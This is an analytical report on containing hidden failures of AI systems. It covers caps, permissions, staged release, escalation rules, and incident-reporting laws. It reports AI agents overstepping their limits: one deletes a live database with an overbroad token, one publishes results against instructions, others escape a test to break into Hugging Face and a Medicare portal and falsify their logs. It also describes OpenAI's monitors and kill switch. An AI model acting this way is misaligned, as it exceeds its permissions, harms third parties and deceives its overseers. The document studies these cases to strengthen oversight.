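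A spending cap has to allow for how long a fault could stay hidden. If an AI agent may pay invoices of up to £5,000 a day, a fault that stays hidden for 83 days could cost £415,000. The company could instead give the agent £20,000 and renew it only after someone has compared the payments with a separate register of suppliers. At most £20,000 could then be lost before each check. However, the checks would take staff time, and payments would be late whenever the money ran out.

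### Permissions and backups

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given an AI coding agent a task in a separate test environment. The agent had trouble with its login details and tried to fix the problem itself, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. It used an access token (a digital key) that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad rights over PocketOS's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent deleted the storage volume that held the live data with a single command, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation.

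The backups were on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The rental companies were missing recent bookings. This failure was not hidden, but it was over before any alarm could have helped, so only limits set beforehand could have prevented the loss. A token valid only for the test environment would have prevented it, whatever the agent's reasons.

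Narrow permissions make extra work for people. Somebody has to create a separate token for each task and replace it when the task changes, and an agent that can't delete anything leaves its temporary files for a person to clear up.

Press reports describe two similar cases since then. In July 2026 a model destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), published on a Russian security news site. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a television programme's finished season. Reports of single incidents don't show how often agents delete data, but in all three cases the agent had access to the live system.

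A backup is safe from the agent only if it sits under a separate account that the agent can't use. To help with a hidden failure, it must also predate the fault. Keeping daily copies for 30 days and monthly copies for another eleven months takes 41 copies and reaches back a year. The copies take up storage, and the old ones keep personal data that the company may have promised to erase.

Restoring an old copy also discards the good work done since. When an AI system has corrupted a few records over several months without anyone noticing, the operator will usually want to repair only those. This is much easier with a log of every record the system changed and its previous contents, stored where the system can't access it.

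### Delay and second approval

Railway eventually recovered the PocketOS data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Two days is enough when a whole database vanishes, because the owner notices within hours, but it is usually too short for a hidden failure. If detection times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 83 days, the chance of detecting the failure within 48 hours is only about 2%. A 50% chance would require a delay of about 58 days, which is practical before destroying a company's old files but not before giving a patient a drug.

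A second person's approval takes less time, but the approver may accept a plausible request as readily as any other user. The approver needs a fact that doesn't come from the AI system. Before a deletion, for example, the storage service could show that the volume holds the live database and that a customer changed it a minute ago. Somebody who approves 200 harmless requests a day will probably approve the harmful one too, so it makes sense to require approval only for irreversible steps.

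### Restricting the cases and the users

An operator can also keep an AI system away from cases that its tests hardly covered. Say the dosing assistant passed 15,000 tests, but only 150 of them involved patients with weak kidneys. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below about 1 in 5,000 for other patients, but could be as high as 1 in 50 for patients with weak kidneys. The hospital group treats 200 such patients a day, so it could face up to four bad doses a day even though the assistant passed every test.

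If pharmacists handled those 200 cases at five minutes each (an invented figure), they would need nearly 17 hours a day, or about two full-time staff. A few thousand more tests on patients with weak kidneys might well be cheaper. The hospital group can calculate this before it knows of any fault, because the calculation depends only on how many tests each group of patients received.

Restricting a system to trained staff helps if the training covers how the system fails. The technician in one Therac-25 accident had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. This made the machine more dangerous because it gave her a reason to keep pressing the key that resumed treatment.

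### AI in industrial plants

In a factory or power station, a wrong output can move machinery while people are standing next to it. In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor or control physical equipment (NSA, 2025). *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC) advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to define safe operating limits for each device. The American Hospital Association recommends the guidance to hospitals for ventilation and life-safety systems (AHA, 2025).

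One of its recommendations is a good example of an independent limit. The plant sends data out to the AI system but gives the system no permanent route back in, so the system can recommend a repair but can't start a motor. But a person has to carry out each recommendation, which may be too slow for a process that needs correction every second.

Other recommendations depend on somebody noticing the failure. The agencies advise returning to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's outputs fall below a set standard, but during a hidden failure the outputs would still appear to meet it. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before staff notice them, so they recommend that staff learn to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses, and keep up their manual skills. All of the document's recommendations are voluntary.

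A limit on the equipment's physical force protects nearby workers more dependably than a person watching a screen. For example, a warehouse robot's motor controller might cap its speed at one metre per second, whatever speed the AI commands. A collision at that speed has a quarter of the energy of one at two metres per second, and a worker has twice as long to step aside. Each trip also takes about twice as long, so the warehouse might apply the limit only where people walk, if a sensor independent of the AI detects whether anyone is there.

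### When does a staged release help?

In a staged release, the operator caps the number of cases. How much harm this prevents depends on why the failure goes unnoticed.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a day and fails in 1 of every 10,000, or one a day. If users recognise 1 failure in 10 and the operator investigates after 5 recognised failures, an average of 50 failures will occur before the investigation begins. This number does not depend on how many cases the service handles per day. At 1% of the original volume, the 50 failures would be spread over about 5,000 days instead of 50.

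Late consequences work differently. If nobody can recognise a failure until 60 days after it happens, the service continues to fail during those 60 days. At full volume that adds 60 failures, and at 1% it adds 0.6. In general,

failures before the alarm = reports needed ÷ share recognised + failures per day × days until harm appears

| Share of full volume | Failures needed for five reports | Added by the 60-day wait | Days until the alarm |
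| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 560 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.6 | 5,060 |

Slow release therefore helps more against late consequences than against failures that users don't recognise. But no operator will stay at 1% for the almost fourteen years shown in the last column. An operator that expands to full volume after a month with no reported problems has postponed most of the harm instead of preventing it.

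The operator can do much better by checking the early cases closely. If experts followed up every case, recognised every failure after 60 days and raised the alarm at the first one, about 61 failures would occur before the alarm at full volume, 7 at a tenth of it and 1.6 at a hundredth. The alarm would come after 61, 70 and 160 days respectively. Starting at a tenth of full volume would avoid almost 90% of the failures and delay the alarm by only nine days, but experts would have to follow up 1,000 cases a day. The best size for the first stage therefore depends partly on how many cases the operator can check.

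A small first stage also reduces the harm that occurs after the problem is noticed, while the operator is responding. If the operator needs a week to switch the service off, seven more failures occur on average at full volume, compared with 0.07 at 1% of that volume.

### Limited access at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the restricted release of a model that can work on a problem by itself for a very long time. OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff. It paused this use after the model took unwanted actions that the tests before deployment had not revealed, including acting outside limits on its access.

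In one case, the model published research results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI withdrew them quickly, but other people had already built on them. The results were harmless, but the case shows that publishing is an irreversible step.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the observed failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access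 and has reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it includes no figures for users, incidents or interruptions. It still supports the case for starting small, because the restriction kept the number of people and tasks low before anyone knew what the model would do. A few weeks without a serious incident are weak evidence that rare failures won't happen, particularly if the monitor missed some.

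The account also shows a weakness in the formula for independent limits. The formula treats dangerous outputs as accidents, but a persistent model may try again after each refusal. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a limit, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. For such a model, a refusal should count as a warning, and a cap on repeated attempts matters more than it would for a simple tool.

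The safeguards also interrupted legitimate work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting the safeguards to reduce these interruptions.

### What restrictions withhold

The main objection to restrictions is that they also keep people from benefiting. Suppose doctors working without the dosing assistant would prescribe a harmful dose in 1 of 1,000 cases, five times as often as the assistant does. Over ninety days, doctors alone would injure 180 people, while using the assistant in every case would injure 36. Limiting the assistant to 1% of cases would therefore lead to about 143 more injuries than using it in all of them.

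The hospital group can't assume that the assistant is better while some of its failures may be hidden. It could find out by randomly assigning half of its cases to each method. With rates this far apart, 15 days of cases, or about 15,000 for each method, would probably be enough to show the difference. But somebody would have to check all 30,000 doses, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each.

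Restrictions also give an operator less experience from which to learn about failures. A service that handles 10,000 cases a day for 30 days without a failure probably has a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. At 1% of that volume, a month without a failure shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. These estimates hold only if people recognise failures and report them. Therac-25 clinics treated patients for years, but they learned of one another's accidents mainly through personal contacts, and AECL told some of them that there had been no accidents. OpenAI learned about its model from a small group of users because somebody was examining what the model did.

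The objection applies mostly to limits on how many people may use a system. A maximum dose or a separate backup preserves nearly all the benefit, so an operator can put these in place first and then allow wider use than would otherwise be safe. Sometimes only a broad restriction is available, and Leveson and Turner see no simple answer to when a regulator should forbid a medical device that also saves lives. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine use of the Therac-25, but it allowed an exception for patients whose need for treatment outweighed the risk.

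## What should be decided before the first warning?

Caps, permissions and backups limit the harm while nobody knows about a fault. Once somebody notices something odd, the length of the exposure window depends on how people respond to weak evidence. In the cases described so far, they mostly waited. FirstEnergy's operator dismissed a phone call from a neighbouring utility, and the clinic in Tyler put its Therac-25 back into service. An AI system's operator can prepare by setting up a response path, which specifies in advance which signal triggers which action, who takes it, by when, and what happens if nobody acts.

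### Why people wait

When failures are rare, most alarms are false, so the person on duty has usually seen many harmless ones. If they stop the system, work piles up and everybody knows who gave the order. Nobody will hear of it if they wait and the alarm is false. Waiting on a real alarm harms future patients, but it is hard to say which of them a quicker decision would have saved.

It is also often unclear who may decide what to do. The warning may reach an engineer who has no authority to stop the system and never reach the manager who does. If three teams receive the same alert, each can assume that another is dealing with it.

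Doubt then favours whatever is already happening. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at its booster rocket manufacturer advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Their data were incomplete, and NASA officials challenged them. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. They couldn't prove it was unsafe, their managers withdrew the advice, and all seven crew members died the next morning. Nobody could have obtained better data in time, so a rule about who had to prove what would have mattered more.

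### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several warnings before July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test that should have kept them off the internet. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission | The activity continued in June |
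| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and closed the weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
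| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and stopped the test |

The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (see also Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

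Signs of hacking are normal during a hacking test, which makes the on-call staff's advice on 27 June easier to understand. Stopping that one run might not have been enough. OpenAI stopped the tests in early July but restarted them within two days, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. The company had fixed the weaknesses it knew about without explaining why its agents kept looking for new ones.

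Containment was slow too. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### The 30-minute rule

Under the new procedure described in the August report, monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, staff still had to do this themselves, and OpenAI was still building a way to end a test when nobody answered a page. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the incident, nevertheless describes the pause as automatic.

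The important change is that people now need a reason to continue. But the rule depends on what counts as a false positive. On 27 June the responders knew which test had caused the alert. They could have called the alert a false positive, because hacking is expected in a hacking test, and let the test run. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would leave less room for that interpretation.

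On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training reached the internet through a configuration error. The company's new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet connection, according to the Russian news site The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

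OpenAI also replayed the July incident, and the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it expanded the monitoring. Both cases also involved behaviour that a monitor could recognise from a log, whereas a plausible but wrong dose would not raise an alert.

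In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central switch that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identifier, and that the servers running the models check with the switch whether the job may continue. A monitor can order the stop itself, which supplies much of the automatic action missing in August. A central register should also make it harder to overlook a running model, as staff did in July. The switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff on duty decided not to stop anything.

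All of this comes from OpenAI's own accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a court confirmed even part of that claim, the table above would list only some of the warnings.

### What a response path contains

A trigger should be something a person can observe and confirm without debate, such as "two harmful doses of the same drug within 30 days". A vague trigger, such as "serious concerns about quality", leaves the decision to whoever is on duty, who is under pressure to keep the system running. Evidence that a safeguard has stopped working, such as a monitor missing a planted fault, should also be a trigger.

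The path names one person on duty at any time, with a deputy. That person may act without asking, because an engineer on call at three in the morning shouldn't need a director's permission to stop a test. In its August report, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

A deadline does little unless something happens when it passes. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call the team leader. If they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops automatically. Most pulls never stop the line, so workers can pull the cord even for small doubts. An operator of an AI system can copy this by making it easy to raise a warning and making the automatic step unpleasant enough that somebody will respond before it happens.

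A fallback has to be ready before the first warning. A plan to "return to manual working" can't be relied on unless someone has checked how many cases the staff can handle in a day without the AI, and whether they still have the forms, reference tables and access rights they need. A hospital can check both by working without the AI for one morning every few months.

People who repair a system in a hurry can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The person on duty should first save the software version, the inputs as the system received them, the outputs and the logs, and suspend any routine deletion. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised service. The copies must be out of the AI system's reach. Forlini reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that the agents had worked to falsify the logs of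 their actions. In September OpenAI recommended storing agents' records where nobody can alter them afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Operators most easily forget to set a condition for restarting in advance. The clinic in Tyler and OpenAI both resumed work before anyone had explained what had gone wrong. A better condition is that somebody has reproduced the failure, explained it, and shown that the repaired system handles the same cases correctly. After the July incident, OpenAI kept many workloads paused until they met a new security standard instead of setting a date, which would have pressured staff to declare the work finished.

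This condition may be impossible to meet for an intermittent fault. Anthropic never reproduced its token-selection bug on one of its models but reversed the change there anyway. The plan should therefore include another way to resume use, such as restarting with fewer cases and having a person check each output.

### A complete path for the dosing assistant

The hypothetical hospital group could use the path below. The thresholds and deadlines are examples, and a real hospital would have to adapt them to its staffing.

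| | Level 1: one bad dose | Level 2: a probable fault | Level 3: severe or spreading harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A pharmacist confirms that one proposed dose was harmful | A second such dose with the same drug or patient group, a failed known-answer test, or a monitor that misses a planted fault | A death or severe injury that a doctor links to a proposed dose, or harmful doses in a second patient group |
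| Person on duty | Duty pharmacist | Duty pharmacist | Medical director on call |
| Deadline | 8 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Action | Check everyone in a similar condition who has had the drug since the last update | Take the affected patient group away from the assistant | Stop all proposals |
| If nobody answers | The alert moves to level 2 | The software removes the group itself, or patients with weak kidneys if the group is unknown | The software stops all proposals itself |
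| Fallback | None needed | Pharmacists set the doses for that group | Doctors set doses, the separate dose-checking program checks them, and pharmacists take the riskiest patients |
| Evidence to save | The case and the software version | All inputs, outputs and logs since the last successful test | The same, plus the provider's records and a list of all patients treated |
| Condition for restarting | The search finds no second case | Staff have explained the fault, and the corrected assistant passes the failed cases | The same, plus approval from a reviewer outside the hospital group and a staged return |

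Suppose the assistant's fault affects one drug in patients with weak kidneys, and staff recognise one bad dose in five. The assistant produces 0.4 bad doses a day, so staff recognise the first one after 12.5 days on average, when about five patients have been injured. The level 1 search finds most of the other four, which triggers level 2 on the same day. About five patients are injured in total, compared with 36 in the opening example. Without the search, staff would wait another 12.5 days on average for a second report, and five more patients would be injured.

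Searches take staff time. If five comparable patients a day receive the drug and an update arrives every 30 days, an average search covers about 75 cases and takes nearly four hours at three minutes each. If staff reported one isolated slip a week, the pharmacists would spend almost 200 hours a year on searches that found nothing. The process normally starts with a report, so if nobody recognises any of the bad doses, only the known-answer tests and the planted faults can start it.

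How sure should the pharmacist be before moving the weak-kidney patients to the fallback? If all that matters is the number of harmful doses, the switch is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is real is higher than

(fallback error rate − normal error rate) ÷ (faulty error rate − normal error rate)

Suppose that, for these patients, the assistant gives a harmful dose in 1 case in 10,000 when it works properly and 1 in 500 when it is faulty. Pharmacists do so in 1 case in 5,000. The break-even chance of a fault is then (0.0002 − 0.0001) ÷ (0.002 − 0.0001), or about 5%. If the fallback were doctors working alone, who err in 1 case in 1,000, it would be about 47%, and the hospital would have to wait until the fault was nearly as likely as not to be real. A good fallback therefore lets a hospital act on a weaker signal. The calculation leaves out the pharmacists' time, which came to nearly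 17 hours a day for 200 patients.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

For decades, medical researchers have decided in advance when to stop a trial. Before a large trial begins, they write down how often the results will be checked and how big a difference between the groups would justify stopping, adjusting that threshold to account for repeated checks. An independent board of doctors and statisticians then examines the results by group. The doctors treating the patients don't see these results, and usually the sponsor doesn't either.

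In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found a hidden failure this way. Doctors were giving encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. The patients' heart traces improved as expected, but after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the investigators' 1989 report. No single doctor could have noticed this, because people with damaged hearts often die. The researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

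A hospital group could set up a similar board for its dosing assistant, with a pharmacist, a doctor and a statistician from outside the group reviewing all confirmed bad doses every month. This would take the decision away from the people who would be burdened by stopping. In trials, the board normally makes a recommendation and the sponsor decides, and boards treat the thresholds as guidance they can depart from for good reason. A hospital could strengthen the arrangement by requiring its director to explain in writing any refusal to follow the board's recommendation. OpenAI has engaged four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, but ITPro describes their task as assessing and reporting, which is less than a trial board does.

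Trials can't reliably detect rare failures. A trial in which 730 patients used the dosing assistant would have only about a 14% chance of including even one bad dose. The board also had a placebo group and a record of every death, whereas most operators have no comparable group of people who don't use the AI and don't follow up everyone who did. They would still need a way to collect evidence before they could apply a stopping rule.

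### Updates approved in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans apply the same idea to software updates. Normally, the manufacturer of a medical device needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to authorise specified future changes together with the device. In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release an update without a new application if it passes the agreed tests, but must withhold it if it fails.

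The provider of the dosing assistant could use such a plan to retrain it every three months on recent cases. The plan might require a minimum accuracy for all patients and a separate minimum for those with weak kidneys. Such a plan matters for hidden failures because many of them begin with an update. It also prevents a provider from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results.

But a plan's usefulness depends on its tests. If the provider tested the faulty update on 2,000 ordinary cases, the chance of finding at least one bad dose would be about 33%. Testing 500 patients with weak kidneys instead would raise the chance to about 63%, because the fault affects 1 in 500 of them. The plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes to the device, so it would not cover one like Anthropic's load-balancing change in 2025, which made an existing fault worse without changing the model.

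The plan authorises updates but does not specify who must withdraw one. An operator can use its contract to fill this gap. The provider could agree to keep the previous version available for 90 days and to let the hospital return to it without asking.

### When switching off is dangerous

In a research laboratory, stopping a model delays work and costs money. OpenAI designed its central switch so that all research models stop if the switch itself breaks, which is sensible there. In a hospital, the same default could mean that a network fault leaves 2,000 patients a day without the dosing assistant.

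By the previous section's figures, switching the faulty assistant off for everyone would raise the number of patients injured from 0.4 to two a day, because doctors working alone make more errors. If pharmacists took over only the 200 patients with weak kidneys, the number would fall to about 0.04 a day, assuming the assistant is sound for everyone else. This is why level 2 takes only one group of patients off the assistant and level 3 keeps the dose-checking program running. Even if that program caught four in five of the doctors' errors, a complete shutdown would lead to 0.4 injuries a day, the same as leaving the assistant on, so it makes sense only when the fault has spread or is worse than anyone thought.

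Shutting down is often unsafe for machines that move. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. A designer has to specify a safe state for each situation, such as being parked in the nearest suitable place, and test how the machine reaches it as carefully as normal operation. For some systems, the safest response is to hold the last setting a person confirmed and call for help.

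### When staff are out of practice

A fallback that relies on people can get worse while the AI is working well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres where experienced doctors began using an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

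Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and the study can't rule out other explanations. It didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Whatever the reason, the unassisted examinations had become less thorough, and those are what a hospital would fall back on.

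New staff may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The experiment measured one short task, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be after a year of work.

A hospital should therefore measure how often its doctors make errors now when they work without the assistant. If lack of practice had doubled their error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, they would be no better than the faulty assistant for patients with weak kidneys, and switching to them would not help even if everybody were certain of the fault.

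Regular practice is the obvious remedy. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it was concerned that constant use of the autopilot was weakening their skills. The dosing assistant could withhold its proposed dose in 1 case out of 20 until the doctor had entered one. This would keep doctors in practice and measure their error rate, and comparing the two doses might expose a fault in the assistant. It would also slow down 100 cases a day, and the hospital might prefer to rely on its pharmacists, who already calculate doses by hand.

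### When the previous version has the same fault

Returning to the previous version is usually the quickest response to a bad update, but that version may also have been wrong. The QRISK2 errors went back to 2009, so no recent version would have been safe. Anthropic's engineers found that a workaround had hidden a deeper bug for months.

Before returning to an earlier version, staff should run the known bad cases through it. If it proposes the same harmful dose, they need a fallback that doesn't use the model. If it proposes the right dose, they have ruled out a repeatable fault in those cases. Detecting a random fault takes many more runs. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean runs of a case show only that the version fails on it less than about 3 times in 1,000.

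The same caution applies to related systems. On 25 July OpenAI stopped work on the model that had led the break-in and on models derived from it. A hospital that uses one provider's software for prescriptions and discharge letters should find out whether both depend on the same faulty part.

### When the rule does not fit

A fixed rule can do harm in a situation its designers never imagined. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, and Cruise had programmed its cars to do so after certain ones. The software wrongly classed this collision as a side impact, so the taxi moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres. Cruise had to recall 950 cars to change the rule.

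A list of situations, however long, covers only those somebody has thought of, so an operator can add a general trigger that lets the person on duty treat any behaviour nobody can explain as level 2. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders could identify the test the activity came from, but they couldn't have given a good reason for agents to be leaving one another messages.

It should also be easier to do more than the rule requires than to do less. At the hospital group, the duty pharmacist could move any alert up a level alone, but would need a signature from a second person, who isn't responsible for the ward's waiting times, to move it down or extend a deadline. If pharmacists move too many alerts up, the hospital will see it in the hours spent on searches and can change the thresholds at the next review, when no alert is open.

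## Who must be told, and how are people already harmed found?

If a hospital shuts down a faulty system without telling anyone outside, other hospitals may keep running the same software, and patients who got a wrong dose last month may still be taking it. Several laws require providers or operators to report failures to the authorities, but these laws rarely uncover hidden failures, because the deadlines start only once somebody knows about the failure. To find the people already harmed, the operator needs to search through past cases, which is called a look-back.

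### Four reporting duties

The table compares one European and three American duties. The EU row follows the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The entries on what counts in California and New York follow Sidhu and colleagues.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days after the provider or operator becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
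| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from a stolen, altered or uncontrolled model; some deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only the deception |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | As in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Only the deception |
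| US medical device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to; for manufacturers and importers, also dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturers: 30 days after becoming aware, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals: 10 working days | Yes, but not for hospitals |

The device rules have applied for decades, and SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor's office described its deadline as 72 hours when the governor signed the law in December 2025.

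The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, Article 73 will have little practical effect. The European Commission was due to issue guidance on the article by 2 August 2025, but published only a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft requires an operator to make the report itself if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

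If the dosing assistant counted as a medical device in the EU, Article 73 would require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries would fall under the EU's medical device rules, which also cover incidents that might have led to serious harm. In the United States, the manufacturer would have to report a harmful dose that a nurse caught in time if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. But the hospital would not have to tell the manufacturer about that dose, so the error may be reported only to a voluntary scheme such as ECRI's, or to nobody.

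### Deadlines that start with awareness

In the opening example, the hospital group recognised the fault on day 83. A regulator would know by day 98 under a 15-day reporting deadline, or by day 85 under a two-day deadline. The stricter deadline saves 13 days, while halving the detection delay would save more than 41.

A short deadline can still matter a lot to other operators. Suppose ten other hospital groups of the same size use the faulty assistant and would stop as soon as the regulator warned them. If they have four injuries a day between them, a warning 13 days earlier would prevent 52 injuries.

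Counting reporting deadlines from awareness can also reward a provider for not looking for incidents. A provider that never audits its system will miss no deadline and have a cleaner record than one that finds incidents, has to report them and perhaps faces an investigation. Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by counting from the day the organisation should have known. American health privacy rules do this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. However, someone has to establish afterwards what a diligent organisation would have found, which is difficult when the failure affects 1 case in 5,000.

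Another remedy is to require providers to look for failures. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. It sets no standard for how rare a failure they must be able to find, so a provider might argue that counting complaints is enough. A regulator could set one, such as a 90% chance of encountering, within 30 days, a failure that occurs in 1 in 5,000 cases. For the dosing assistant, that would mean checking about 11,500 of the month's 60,000 cases. At three minutes per case, pharmacists would need about 575 hours, but the separate dose-checking program could do it easily.

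### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an AI agent research public medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and it read internal program files and settings. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

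The dates below come from Information Age and from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The break-in took place on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this in a review of past agent activity | 54 |
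| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency tells Australia's cyber intelligence service | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 93 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public a few days later. He criticised OpenAI for the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

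If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, the government would have known by 26 August, 15 days sooner than it did. With a two-day limit, it would have known 28 days sooner than it did. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. California's law would probably not have required a report at all, because it counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured.

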